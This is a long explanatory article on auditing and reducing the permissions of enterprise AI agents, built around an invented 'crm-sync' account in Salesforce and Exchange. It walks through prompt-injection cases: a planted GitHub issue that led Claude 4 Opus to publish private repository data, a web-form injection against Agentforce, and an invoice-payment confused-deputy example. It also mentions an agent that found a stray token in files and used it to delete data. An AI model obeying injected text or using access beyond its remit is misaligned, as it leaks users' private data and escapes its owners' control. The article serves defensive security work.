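ServiceNow lets an administrator withhold some of an employee's roles from the agent they direct, so that the agent can do less than the employee. This feature, called role masking, doesn't work for agents that run under their own fixed account.

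Unattended jobs are the main exception, because an agent that sorts new cases overnight, for example, has no employee to act for. Oracle's *Identity propagation, agent-team building blocks, security personas, and layered controls* explains that a developer needs an additional privilege to schedule a team of agents to run under a service account. That requirement restricts who can create the job, but the account's permissions still determine what the job can reach.

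Similarly, a customer who chats with a support agent usually has no account in the company's database. Salesforce's *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents* tells administrators to classify such an agent's actions as public or private and to set up authentication for those that involve sensitive data. If an administrator wrongly classifies an action as public, a stranger can use the agent's access.

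Employees may also have too much access. If the invented company's IT director has an administrator profile, an agent acting for the director can do almost everything to customer records that it could through crm-sync. In a less extreme example from Salesforce, an agent that needs only customer details and case history inherits a service representative's access to sales forecasts, billing data and internal notes. The agent might open those records even if the representative never has.

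Permissions can change during a long task, too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says that a revocation must interrupt agents that are already working, so checking permissions once at the start isn't enough. Suppose Lee moves to another team while the agent is summarizing 200 cases for her. If the agent checked her access only before the first case, it would still summarize the other 199.

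### An outsider's text and the GitHub token

An agent that acts as the user is still vulnerable to prompt injection, because the user may have a right to the data that the attacker wants. In Parkinson and colleagues' GitHub example, the assistant acts as the programmer through a classic personal access token with the "repo" scope. With about 40 tools and the 50 repositories in their worked example, it has up to 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, but it needs only two to summarize one repository's issues.

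Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed how an outsider could exploit an agent's access to private repositories. Anyone can post an issue on a public repository, and the researchers posted one that contained instructions for an agent. When the user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, the model followed those instructions and published information from the user's private repositories, including a salary and a plan to move to South America. The researchers set up the repositories for the demonstration, so it isn't evidence of a theft from a real company.

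heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* notes that the demonstration didn't rely on a bug in GitHub's tool server. The agent could read private data because it worked through the user's account. By default the application asked the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

Invariant Labs sells software for restricting agents, so it had a reason to call the problem "critical." But similar weaknesses have continued to appear. According to the identity software company Curity, researchers at Noma Security found in July 2026 that an issue filed by an outsider could make GitHub's own Agentic Workflows leak private data.

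By the formal definition above, the programmer's assistant was not a confused deputy, because the programmer was allowed to read the private repositories. Surapani and colleagues use the term more broadly, which fits better here because the outsider who wrote the instructions had no such permission. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without passing on the restriction that the user authorized only reading. The payment system receives a valid credential and makes the payment.

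One way to narrow the programmer's access on GitHub is to use a fine-grained token, which can be limited to chosen repositories and permissions. Parkinson and colleagues say that a token with read access to the single repository would have prevented the leak. But GitHub acknowledges that fine-grained tokens can't yet do everything classic tokens can. For example, one fine-grained token can't cover several organizations, so some programmers have a practical reason to keep using classic tokens.

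The tool server has its own limits on which tools the assistant can use. It now hides tools that a classic token's scopes don't allow (GitHub, 2026). This does little for the programmer, because the "repo" scope gives full access to public and private repositories. Developers can also choose individual tools, such as those for reading issues and files (GitHub, 2025). With only those two enabled, the assistant could still read private code but couldn't publish it through the tool server.

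### The Agentforce flaw

Noma Security found a similar flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. An outsider could put instructions in a company's public sales inquiry form, and the agent might follow them when an employee later asked about the inquiry. The agent could then have sent customer contacts and sales information to a web address whose registration had expired but that Salesforce still trusted.

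Salesforce secured the address and, in 2025, released patches that stop Agentforce agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. Neither change helps the model distinguish data from instructions. The Hacker News (2025) quotes a comment describing the control as a defense for use "after a successful prompt injection." Curity knows of no business that the flaw harmed.

Blocking untrusted addresses doesn't prevent harmful changes inside Salesforce. In August 2025, Salesforce announced in its *Security Advisories* that a person would have to confirm certain standard Agentforce actions, including canceling an order and resetting a password. It advised customers to require confirmation for sensitive actions they had built themselves.

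### The rule of two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) assumes that developers can't yet reliably detect prompt injection. Until they can, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It processes input that an outsider may have written.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change data or settings, or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. A session lasts as long as the agent keeps the same material in its context, the text the model can draw on.

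Good evidence supports Meta's assumption. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, summarizes an October 2025 study of 12 published defenses against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the defenses' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but when the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

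The hypothetical support agent follows the rule as designed, but breaks it once the company connects it through the crm-sync account, because the account's mailbox permissions let the agent communicate externally. Someone who reviewed only the design would miss this violation.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) proposed an earlier version of the idea to prevent data theft. Removing the three mailbox rights would satisfy that version, because it covers external communication but not changes to data. Under Meta's rule, the company must also remove crm-sync's 23 unneeded permissions to create, update or delete records. The agent can keep the right to create drafts, because a person reviews them.

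Agents remember what they have read even after they lose access to it. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose counting every property the agent has had since the session began. In their simulated attack, an agent reads private code, loses access to it and then asks to publish something, and the system refuses. Meta's more permissive version lets an agent browse the web first and then open internal systems, provided that it can no longer communicate externally. This allows more useful work, but it's only safe if the developer has closed every outward channel.

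The rule depends on correct labels. If a developer overlooks a tool's ability to send data out, the agent can have all three properties without anyone noticing. Parkinson and colleagues also warn that their method can't follow data that an agent passes to an unrelated agent. The rule blocks some legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public repository, unless the owner approves an exception.

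Willison liked the rule but objected that an agent with no private data can still do harm if it reads outsiders' text and can change things. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" includes any system that matters to the user's security, and Meta relabeled the two-property combinations in its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk." This reply answers the objection but makes the rule harder to apply, because developers must decide which systems matter to the user's security.

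Meta itself says that the rule doesn't protect against excessive privileges or an agent's own mistakes. For instance, no one has reported that an outsider's text played a part in the PocketOS deletion. Human approval is a weak substitute for removing a property, since people approve requests without reading them, and there may be nobody to ask when a background job runs.

The rule also doesn't stop one employee from seeing another's data. An agent that takes requests only from staff, reads the personnel database and can't change or send anything has just one of the three properties. If it runs under a shared account, it can still show a trainee everyone's salaries.

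## Finding the gaps before launch

A pre-launch audit compares what an agent's permissions let it do with what it is meant to do, before it goes live. Permissions are harder to cut after launch because people come to rely on a working agent and don't want to disrupt it. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says that companies plan to restrict a new agent once they understand it better, but rarely do so.

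The audit has eight steps:

1. Write down the intended scope as pairs of operations and resources, such as "read, cases."
2. List every account, token and tool server the agent can reach, including credentials in files on the machine where it runs.
3. Work out what each account can do, counting its profile, permission sets, groups and any permission that overrides sharing settings.
4. List every right to send messages in another name.
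5. Record an owner, a purpose and a date of last use for each account and token.
6. Subtract the intended scope from the effective authority.
7. Attempt the forbidden operations under the agent's real account, using test data.
8. Decide whether to remove, restrict or accept each gap, and record who approved the decision.

The support manager should write down the agent's intended scope before anyone reviews the account's permissions, because someone who starts from the permissions can usually think of a use for each one. The manager should do this rather than the account's administrator because the manager knows the job.

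OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends a similar inventory, covering pilots as well as live agents. OpenAI sells agents and benefits if customers feel able to deploy them, but its advice applies equally to competitors' products. The paper also suggests ranking the gaps by the worst outcome an agent can cause before somebody else has to make a decision. The hypothetical support agent, used as designed, can at worst produce a bad draft, because an employee decides whether to send it. If the agent uses crm-sync, it can send a payment request from the finance director's mailbox. The paper adds that approving outgoing messages does not undo an agent's access to sensitive records it has already read, so the audit has to cover reading as well.

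### Salesforce permissions and tokens

A reviewer who reads only a Salesforce user's profile may miss permissions that come from permission sets. A 2021 Salesforce post provides queries that search both profiles and permission sets. One finds administrators, defined as users with both Customize Application and Modify All Data. Another finds privileged users, who have at least one of Customize Application, Modify All Data, Manage Users or View All Data. A reviewer can also search for users with View All or Modify All on a single type of record.

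The administrator query only finds users who get both Customize Application and Modify All Data from the same profile or permission set. It misses a user who gets one from a profile and the other from a permission set, which the post doesn't mention. The query for privileged users returns that user, but on two rows that the reviewer has to combine. A user who has the same permission from two sources can also appear more than once, so the number of rows overstates the number of users.

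Salesforce recommends running the queries in a recently refreshed sandbox, a copy of the live system. The copy must be newer than the last change to the agent's account, or the results will be out of date.

The post suggests that administrators make up 1% to 4% of users. In a company with 400 Salesforce users, that allows 4 to 16 administrators, and crm-sync could be one of them without attracting attention, so the reviewer needs to read the names on the list as well as count them.

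These queries find accounts but not the applications that log in through them. Administrators can find the applications in the token records described in Salesforce's *OauthToken*. Each record gives the application's name, the token's user, the date of last use and the number of uses. The settings page described in Salesforce's *Manage Current OAuth Connected App Sessions* also shows the date of first use and lets an administrator revoke or block an application.

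The token records are especially useful for a shared account. If the support agent and the abandoned marketing tool both connect to crm-sync through OAuth, each has its own token with its own date of last use. The records don't show what either application did.

The list of tokens can also be incomplete with no sign that anything is missing. A reviewer who lacks the Customize Application permission sees only their own tokens. The query stops at 2,500 records, so Salesforce advises counting the tokens first. The settings page leaves out applications with no current token, so it would not show a program that logs in with a password.

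### Sending rights

An administrator has to run three commands in Exchange to see the three mailbox rights, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Report Who Uses SendAs Permission* (2020) explains.

| Right | Command | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full Access | Get-MailboxPermission | the output may name a group instead of its members |
| Send As | Get-RecipientPermission | a search by account may give unexpected results |
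| Send on Behalf | Get-Mailbox | the reviewer has to check every mailbox |

A reviewer can search Send As rights by mailbox, to find everyone who can send as the finance director, or by account, to find every mailbox crm-sync can send as. An audit needs the second search, but Microsoft warns in *Get-RecipientPermission* that this search doesn't always return the expected results. It is safer to list every Send As right in the company and look for crm-sync in the output.

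Exchange stores Send on Behalf as a property of each mailbox. Slipstick Systems' *Find Users with Send On Behalf Permission* gives a command that checks every mailbox and saves the results in a spreadsheet. An administrator who checked only the shared mailboxes, such as billing, would miss a right that the finance director had granted personally.

None of these commands shows the application version of Mail.Send, which lets an application send email as anyone in the company. It is listed on the application's page in Microsoft Entra, the service that manages accounts and applications for Microsoft's cloud products. A reviewer who finds it there must go back to Exchange to check whether an administrator has restricted it to named mailboxes. If the company also uses Google Workspace, the reviewer needs to check the Google admin console for domain-wide delegation.

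### Why no single console shows everything

Each system stores permissions only for its own resources. Salesforce has no record that crm-sync can send mail from the finance director's mailbox, and Exchange has no record that crm-sync has an administrator profile in Salesforce. The account in this invented example might also be called "crm-sync" in Salesforce and "Marketing Connector" in Entra, and only somebody who remembered the original project would connect the two. The agent's tools are defined separately, usually in a configuration file.

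Microsoft Defender for Cloud Apps, a security product, is a partial exception. According to Microsoft, it shows which applications users have connected to Microsoft 365, Google Workspace and Salesforce through OAuth, what permissions they have and who granted them. That would help a company find a grant like the "Allow All" approval at Vercel. But an OAuth grant doesn't show what the Salesforce account behind it can do, so a reviewer still has to combine several lists by hand.

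### Testing forbidden operations

A reviewer can test the combined list's predictions of what the systems will allow by trying some of the operations. The test requests should use crm-sync's credential directly, without the language model, because if the model declines to delete a case, the reviewer won't learn whether the account could have deleted it.

Most of these tests can run in a sandbox, and each forbidden operation that succeeds confirms a gap. The reviewer logs in as crm-sync, creates, edits and deletes a dummy case, then tries to create a new user. To test mail access, the reviewer can warn the billing mailbox's owner, then send a message marked as a test from that mailbox to an inbox the reviewer controls.

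Once an administrator has closed the gaps, the reviewer should repeat the tests on dummy records in the live system, because its settings may differ from the sandbox's. The reviewer should also test the agent's three permitted operations, in case the changes broke one. OpenAI recommends trying plausible ways around a control as well as the expected route. If a tool blocks a request to delete a case, for instance, the reviewer should send the same request straight to the database's API.

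What users can access through an agent needs a separate test. Prashanth (2026), in *What does your Rovo pre-activation permission audit actually cover?*, asked other customers of the software company Atlassian how they check permissions before turning on its AI assistant, Rovo. Gina Paciulli, who works for an Atlassian partner, advised reviewing access as typical users, such as a contractor or a support analyst, because administrators are often wrong about what these users can see. At the invented company, the reviewer could log in as Lee, the trainee, and ask the agent to show a billing dispute.

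### The findings for crm-sync

The table gives the results of the invented company's audit. The first nine rows account for all 35 authorities.

| Authority | Count | Evidence | Does the agent need it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read cases | 1 | View All Data, from the privileged-user query | yes, but only support cases | restrict |
| Read contacts | 1 | same query | yes | keep |
| Create draft replies | 1 | administrator profile | yes | keep |
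| Create, update and delete cases and contacts | 6 | worked on dummy records | no | remove |
| Read, update and delete draft replies | 3 | administrator profile | no | remove |
| All operations on invoices | 4 | administrator profile; the finance team mentions a year-end job | no | move the job to its own account, then remove |
| All operations on accounts, leads, opportunities and campaigns | 16 | administrator profile | no | remove |
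| Send from the support and billing mailboxes | 2 | Send As, from Get-RecipientPermission | no | remove |
| Send from the finance director's mailbox | 1 | Send on Behalf, from Get-Mailbox | no | remove first |
| Manage users and permissions | not counted | Manage Users, from the privileged-user query | no | remove |
| Marketing vendor's token | not counted | last used in 2023, from the token records | no | revoke |

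Anyone who has the vendor's token can log in as crm-sync, even though the token doesn't add to the agent's authority. The reviewer found the token only by listing tokens as well as permissions.

Restricting the agent to support cases keeps it away from billing disputes, but Lee could still use it to read her colleagues' support cases. The company accepts this because support employees often cover for one another and a separate token for each employee would delay the launch. Ruiz, the head of support, approves the exception until June 30, 2027. Without an end date, it could easily become another permission that nobody remembers granting.

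The approver should be someone who would be held responsible for any damage. Nandakumara argues in Zorz's article that the business leader who approved the agent should be responsible for what it does, while the security chief sets the limits on its access. He also thinks an agent should not be in use if nobody can name its owner. Ruiz is therefore a suitable approver for access to support cases, but could not reasonably accept a risk to the finance director's mailbox.

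### Rare jobs and short logs

The invented reviewer learned of the year-end job by asking the finance team. Salesforce's logs might not have revealed it. Salesforce's *An Architect’s Guide to Event Monitoring* gives a six-month limit for both the login history and the Setup Audit Trail, which records changes to settings. A six-month login history has about an even chance of missing a job that runs once a year, and it doesn't show what the job did even if the login appears. Neither log goes back far enough to show who gave crm-sync an administrator profile in 2019.

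Event logs contain more detail, but the free version covers only a few event types and keeps them for one day, so it would probably miss even a monthly job.

Salesforce's own pages differ on how long the paid version keeps log files. The architect's guide says up to a year, while *Learn the Core Concepts of Event Monitoring* says up to 30 days. The guide gives 30 days as the limit for a different format of the same data, which may explain the discrepancy. It also warns that the files can have gaps. Even a complete year is less than the 13 months needed to be sure of catching an annual job, so a company that wants a longer history has to export its logs regularly.

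### Inherited access and stray credentials

An account can get access through a group, and that group may belong to another group. For example, Microsoft's *Get-EXOMailboxPermission* notes that some groups inherit mailbox permissions by default. If the command's output names a group, the reviewer has to list its members, including the members of any groups inside it. Otherwise, a search of the output for "crm-sync" will miss any access that account has through a group.

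In the Atlassian discussion, Paciulli describes groups left over from old migrations that still grant access even though nobody owns them. Prashanth says Rovo works from a site's actual permissions, whatever its administrators intended. These are practitioners' observations, and neither person says how common the problem is.

Credentials in files, like the token the agent found at PocketOS, are harder to find because they may have no connection to the agent's assigned account. A reviewer can use software that recognizes common key formats to scan the folders and code the agent can read. The scan will miss an ordinary password in a text file, and it goes out of date quickly, since a customer might paste a new password into a support case the next morning.

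### Changes after the audit

An agent can be assigned a new permission set after it passes its audit. Salesforce's *Using the Audit Trail* explains that the Setup Audit Trail records these assignments, so an administrator can look for them later. Salesforce's paid monitoring product can send an alert when somebody changes an important permission. A cheaper method is to save the results of the audit's queries, rerun the queries every week and compare the new results with the saved ones.

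That comparison won't catch a change in a tool. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write data, even if nobody at the company using it has changed a setting. It recommends blocking new functions until the person responsible has reviewed them, and repeating the security review whenever an agent gets new tools, data or autonomy. Salesforce recommends auditing users' permissions with each of its releases, or more often in companies with high staff turnover or very sensitive data.

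### Several agents together

Two agents can each pass an audit and still do something together that nobody approved. Suppose the invented company fixes crm-sync and then adds a second agent that improves the tone of draft replies and sends them, but cannot read private contact records. The support agent can read those records but cannot send mail. If an attacker's message leads the support agent to put a customer's details in a draft, the second agent may send them.

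Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find dangerous combinations from permissions alone. The company first arranges its resources in a tree of divisions, departments and systems. The distance between two different resources is:

distance = sensitivity multiplier × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both resources, counting the top of the tree as 0. Resources in different divisions are therefore farther apart than resources in the same department. The multiplier ranges from 1 to 2 and depends on the more sensitive of the two resources.

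The method then finds pairs of agents connected either by a resource that one can write to and the other reads, or by the ability to message each other. For pairs that share a resource, it calculates the greatest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. If that distance reaches a threshold chosen by the company, the method counts the second agent's permissions as part of the first agent's reach, on the assumption that the first can influence the second. It flags agents linked in this way if one controls an approval that gives the other access, or if their combined reach crosses a boundary the company wants to maintain.

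In Parisel's worked example, one agent can write to wire transfers in the finance department and to a queue of signing approvals. Another agent reads the queue and can open the contents list for a software release in the engineering department. The two departments share a branch at depth 1, so the distance is 1.75 × 2^−3, or about 0.22, well below the limit of 0.5 for a single agent. Each agent passes on its own, but the method flags the pair because the distance meets the threshold for influence, which Parisel also sets at about 0.22, and the first agent's approval unlocks the second agent's access.

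But it would miss the invented company's two agents. The support agent writes only drafts and the second agent reads only drafts, so the distance between them is zero, which is below any positive threshold. The contact records would enter the calculation only if the agents could also message each other directly.

Parisel acknowledges that the model also does not account for time, workflow state or delays in revoking access, and does not distinguish between reading a record and deleting it. It also depends on the company to map and label its resources correctly. Parisel has not tested the model on real systems, so nobody knows how many of its warnings would be false.

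A company with only a few agents can use a simpler check. The reviewer can list every place that one agent writes to and another reads from, then apply Meta's rule of two to each connected pair as if it were a single agent. Together, the support agent and the sending agent read outsiders' messages, have access to private data and communicate externally, so the pair breaks the rule.

### Can companies do this?

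Surveys suggest that many companies would struggle to complete the audit, but their sponsors sell products to fix the problem. Illumio, whose software restricts connections between systems, published a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in October 2026. Zorz reports that 84% claimed to have visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Both can be true because a company can monitor connections without recording each operation. The lower figure matters more for an audit that needs to establish what an account has been doing.

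Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* that 26% of survey respondents said an AI tool had connected to a system without security approval, and 24% said AI had accessed data it should not have reached. Some companies presumably had such cases without noticing. While 69% agreed that limiting AI's access matters more than predicting every threat, only 25% named defining an agent's permitted actions as one of their two main controls. Respondents could choose only two, so others may also define permitted actions but rely more on other controls.

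The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at organizations with at least 1,000 employees on behalf of Cequence Security, which sells protection for APIs and AI agents. According to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents least-privilege access. The 94% includes people who were only "somewhat" confident (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*).

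Mascellino also reports that 47% lacked a reliable inventory of their agents, so they could not be sure they were auditing all of them, and that 46% could not easily produce a record of everything a particular agent had done in the past 30 days. About 30% of pilot projects had stopped, and many of these had left their credentials and access in place.

In the EMA survey, only 3% of respondents, or about six organizations, said their agents shared or inherited credentials from user or service accounts. If that is accurate, arrangements like crm-sync are rare in large companies, which suggests the problem is smaller than the survey's sponsor implies. But the true share may be higher, because another 32% required a unique identity for every agent without enforcing the rule consistently, and a company with no reliable inventory may not know which accounts its agents use. Even an agent with its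 own identity can reach an old account through one of its tools.

A Cloud Security Alliance survey, paid for by the identity security company Token Security, gives another reason to doubt respondents' confidence. While 68% said they were highly confident in their visibility into AI agents, 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. Some of those discoveries may reflect well on the companies, since finding unknown agents usually requires looking for them.

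## Reducing an integration account to what the agent needs

An administrator can close the gaps found in an audit by removing permissions from the old account, or by building a new account for the agent and then retiring the old one. The crm-sync account gets its access to records from a single administrator profile, so replacing that profile would at once change access for every program that uses the account. A new account may take longer to set up, but it starts with no permissions, and the older programs keep working while the administrator adds what the agent needs.

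### A separate account for each program

In a developer guide, Salesforce recommends giving every outside application its own integration user, permission set and connected app (the record that represents the application inside Salesforce). Applications then no longer have permissions they hold only because they share an account. The hypothetical support agent loses the invoice permissions that the year-end job needs, and the job loses the agent's access to cases. Each recorded login then belongs to one program, and an administrator who suspects a leak can replace that program's secret without interrupting the others.

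Salesforce says its Enterprise, Unlimited and Performance editions include five integration licenses. A company with more than five integrations has to buy more licenses to keep a separate account for each, so it has a reason to start sharing accounts again.

A separate account is no improvement, though, if someone gives it crm-sync's old administrator profile.

### Starting from a minimal profile

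Salesforce's integration license comes with a profile called Minimum Access – API Only Integrations, which restricts the account to API logins. Administrators can't remove that restriction, and any other permissions should come from permission sets.

Even this profile needs checking, because Salesforce acknowledges a fault that added permissions to it when it first appeared in a customer's system. Salesforce advises administrators to remove those permissions. The profile's predecessor, which long-standing customers may still have, wrongly gave accounts access to custom objects, which are record types that a company defines itself. An integration user set up carefully in 2023 may therefore have access that nobody chose to give it. Salesforce also recommends checking for new permissions after copying the set-up from a sandbox to the live system.

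For the invented support agent, the administrator creates a permission set that allows it to read cases, read contacts and create draft replies. Without View All Data, the sharing settings apply to the agent again. It owns no cases and so can't see any until the administrator adds a sharing rule that opens the support team's cases to it. If the company also keeps contacts private, the agent needs a second rule to see them. The administrator can also hide fields the agent doesn't need, such as dates of birth. The sharing rules and hidden fields reduce what a thief could copy, but they don't change the count of authorities, which is based on record type.

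OAuth scopes can further limit what an agent does with an account. OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarizes a person's email. If it logs in with a read-only scope, an attacker's message can't make it forward the contents of the inbox, because the token doesn't allow sending. Scopes work well for distinctions as broad as reading versus sending, but the administrator still needs the account's own permissions to separate support cases from billing disputes.

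### Limits on the credential

Software can log in to Salesforce without a person present by using an OAuth method called the client credentials flow. The application sends an ID and a secret and receives an access token for one integration user account, which the administrator chose in advance. When the token expires, the application sends the ID and secret again. Unlike the method used at Klue, this one issues no refresh token that an attacker could steal.

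The ID and secret are still valuable because they work much like a username and password. Salesforce warns developers not to use the method for software that can't keep a secret. An agent that can search files on its own machine is arguably such software, as the PocketOS deletion showed. The developer should store the secret with the tool's code on a separate server, so that the agent can use the tool without being able to read the secret.

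An administrator can also restrict the network addresses from which the account may log in, which makes a stolen credential harder to use. The Klue thieves entered customers' Salesforce systems directly, and allowing logins only from Klue's own addresses might have stopped them, if Klue used fixed ones. The restriction doesn't reduce what the agent can do, and it doesn't protect against prompt injection, because the resulting requests come from an allowed address.

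A named owner and an expiry date prevent access from becoming stale. NHIMG, an industry group focused on accounts used by software, advises companies to link each account to an owner and to an event that triggers its removal, such as the tool's retirement. The expiry date ends access if nobody notices that event. It can also stop a working agent at an inconvenient time, so the owner should get a warning a few weeks before.

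| Control | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account | permissions that only other programs need | permissions too broad for the agent's own job |
| Minimal profile and permission set | operations the agent doesn't need | misuse of the operations it does need |
| Narrow OAuth scopes | whole kinds of access, such as sending | differences between individual records |
| Network address limits | use of a stolen credential from elsewhere | everything the agent itself does |
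| Short-lived tokens | old tokens that still work | a stolen secret that can obtain new tokens |
| Owner and expiry date | future stale access | excess that exists today |

### Confining an application to chosen mailboxes

The support agent sends no mail, so the company can remove all three of crm-sync's mailbox rights. Suppose the company also has an invoicing program that needs to send mail, but only from the billing mailbox. Because the program has the application version of Mail.Send, it can send from all 400 mailboxes.

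Microsoft (2022) conceded in *Announcing Public Preview of Role Based Access Control for Applications* that organization-wide grants lead to applications with too many privileges. The new feature, which became fully available in July 2023, lets an administrator give an application a permission for only some mailboxes. Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online* describes the steps. The administrator first defines a scope, which selects mailboxes by a property such as group membership. They then register the application in Exchange and assign it a role, such as "Application Mail.Send", within that scope.

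After these steps, the invoicing program can still send from all 400 mailboxes. Exchange adds the new permission to the one the program already has in Entra:

mailboxes it can send from = mailboxes allowed in Entra ∪ mailboxes allowed in Exchange

The Entra permission covers all 400 mailboxes and the Exchange role covers one of them, so the integration account can still reach all 400. It is limited to one mailbox only when the administrator removes the Entra permission.

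Microsoft's command for checking whether an application's Exchange roles cover a given mailbox would miss this mistake because it ignores Entra permissions. It would correctly report that the Exchange role doesn't cover the finance director's mailbox, even though the program could still send from it. The command also shows changes immediately, although they take between 30 minutes and two hours to reach the application. A safer test is to wait two hours and then have the program try to send from a test mailbox outside the scope.

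Some companies already restrict Mail.Send with an older feature, the application access policy, which limits only the Entra permission. Microsoft tells administrators who are replacing such a policy to assign the Exchange role first, then remove the Entra permission, and then delete the policy. If they deleted the policy before removing the Entra permission, the program could send from every mailbox until the permission was removed.

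Office 365 IT Pros' *Use RBAC for Applications to Control App Use of the Mail.Send Permission* points out that the same method can confine Mail.ReadWrite, which otherwise lets an application read and change items in any mailbox. When an application sends mail, the scope controls only which mailbox the message comes from, so an application confined to the billing mailbox can still email anyone unless the company adds a mail rule that limits the recipients.

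### Repairing crm-sync

The order of the work matters because other programs may depend on the old account. For the invented company, the table shows how many authorities the agent can use and how many crm-sync still has, from the audit's findings to the end of the repair.

| Step | What the company does | Agent | crm-sync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 35 | 35 |
| Remove the worst risk | ends the right to send from the finance director's mailbox | 34 | 34 |
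| Observe | checks logins and tokens, and asks each team what it runs | 34 | 34 |
| Build | creates one account for the agent and one for the year-end job | 34 | 34 |
| Test | tries permitted and forbidden operations in a sandbox | 34 | 34 |
| Switch | moves the agent and the job to their new accounts | 3 | 34 |
| Revoke | cancels the old tokens and the other two mailbox rights | 3 | 32 |
| Disable | blocks all logins to crm-sync | 3 | 0 |
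| Watch | looks for failed jobs and refused requests | 3 | 0 |

The company starts with the finance director's mailbox because access to it could cause the greatest loss and the company can ask the director whether anything legitimate uses it. The support manager has already written down what access the agent should have, so the company observes crm-sync only to find out who else depends on the account.

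The switch immediately reduces the agent's authorities from 34 to 3 only if the company also deletes crm-sync's credential from every place the agent can reach. If a copy remains in a configuration file, the agent can still use all 34 until the company revokes or disables them.

Before disabling the account, the administrator should also end its open sessions and look for any users and permission sets that crm-sync created, because disabling the account would not remove them.

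The agent keeps only the three authorities in its intended scope, so its excess falls from 91% to zero. It also meets Meta's rule of two again. The year-end job has a separate account with the two authorities it needs, reading and updating invoices. The company now has 5 authorities across two accounts, down from 35 in one.

The repair doesn't make the three authorities harmless, because support cases can still contain passwords and Ruiz's exception for the support team still applies.

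### What if something stops working?

Administrators often leave old accounts alone because they fear breaking something nobody remembers. MegRTLit's outage showed that this fear is reasonable, and the logs may not go back far enough to rule out a similar outage.

Working in stages makes such a failure smaller and easier to trace. If the company removed all of crm-sync's access in one evening and three jobs failed the next morning, it would have to work out which permission each job had lost. If it instead removed access to campaigns in the first week, to leads in the second and so on, the latest removal would be the likely cause of any new failure. This takes longer, so the company should start with the permissions that could do the most damage. If it starts with the easiest removals, it may leave the most dangerous permission in place for months.

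Salesforce advises keeping the previous profile and permission sets for one or two months after moving an integration to a new set-up, in case the administrator has to restore them quickly. That is long enough for an integration that runs every day, but a year-end job might not run in that time. The company can keep the old permission sets and the disabled crm-sync account for 13 months at almost no cost.

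An old integration account shouldn't stay enabled with working tokens. Leaving it open "just in case" creates the same problem as Klue's forgotten credential, even though the account was kept deliberately.

Some jobs fail without producing an error message. A nightly export might stop, and the team that uses it might notice only when it prepares a quarterly report. Administrators should therefore look for logins that have stopped as well as for error messages, and ask each team to confirm that its data is still arriving.

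In a few cases, creating a new account is the wrong method. Dropbox Sign's customers, for example, can't change the connected user without disrupting open signature requests and templates. They can instead keep the user and reduce its permissions step by step, saving the old profile in case they need to restore it. The objection therefore justifies removing access carefully, but not leaving all of it in place. It is weakest for sending rights, which are the most dangerous and which a mailbox's owner can usually explain.

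### When the platform has no narrower permission

Sometimes even a careful administrator can't narrow the access. Microsoft's Graph permissions cover a whole organization by design, as Michev (2026) explains on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, so an application with User.Read.All can read the profile of every user in the directory. Some services, including Exchange, have their own way to restrict such permissions, but others may not. Software can also need a broad permission for a small task. For example, peter.g's Docusign integration could attach a document only with Modify All Data.

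The company can then narrow the tool instead of the account. OWASP recommends tools with one specific function over open-ended ones, such as a tool that only writes files rather than one that runs any command. In peter.g's case, a developer could write a small program that holds the broad credential and accepts only requests to attach a given document to a given record. The agent could call the program but couldn't use the credential for anything else. The account would keep its full access, so anyone who stole the credential could still change every record. An error in the program might also let the agent do more than intended. The program should run on a separate machine with a fixed network address.

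If an agent only needs to read data, the company can copy the necessary records into a separate database each night and connect the agent to the copy. The agent then can't alter the originals or see records that the copy leaves out. The copy may be up to a day out of date, which matters more for open support cases than for last year's sales.

OWASP treats logging and limits on the number of requests as ways to reduce damage rather than prevent it. Suppose that, in the earlier refund example, the mail system let the agent send only ten messages a day and an employee checked them each evening. The first day's mistakes would cost at most $4,800, compared with $24,000 for all 50 promises.

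If the remaining risk is too great, an employee can do that part of the work instead of the agent. Otherwise, someone responsible for the possible damage has to accept the excess permissions until a set date and ask the vendor for a narrower permission in the meantime.

### Advice and binding rules

Nearly all the published guidance on these accounts is advisory. OWASP has one list of risks for applications that use language models and another for non-human identities, the accounts and credentials that software uses. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes a report on managing the risks of agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, proposes a project on the subject. Salesforce's Agent Integration Protocols are the exception, because they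 are part of the contract for using its APIs.

| Guidance | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP on excessive agency | fewer tools, narrower functions and fewer permissions | advice |
| OWASP on non-human identities | removal of unused accounts, excess permissions, long-lived secrets and shared accounts | advice |
| Bengio and colleagues | access limited to the current task; traceable, time-limited credentials | advice |
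| Booth and colleagues | nothing yet; the paper asks for comments | consultation |
| Salesforce's protocols | least privilege, no disguised identity, no shared credentials | binding by contract |

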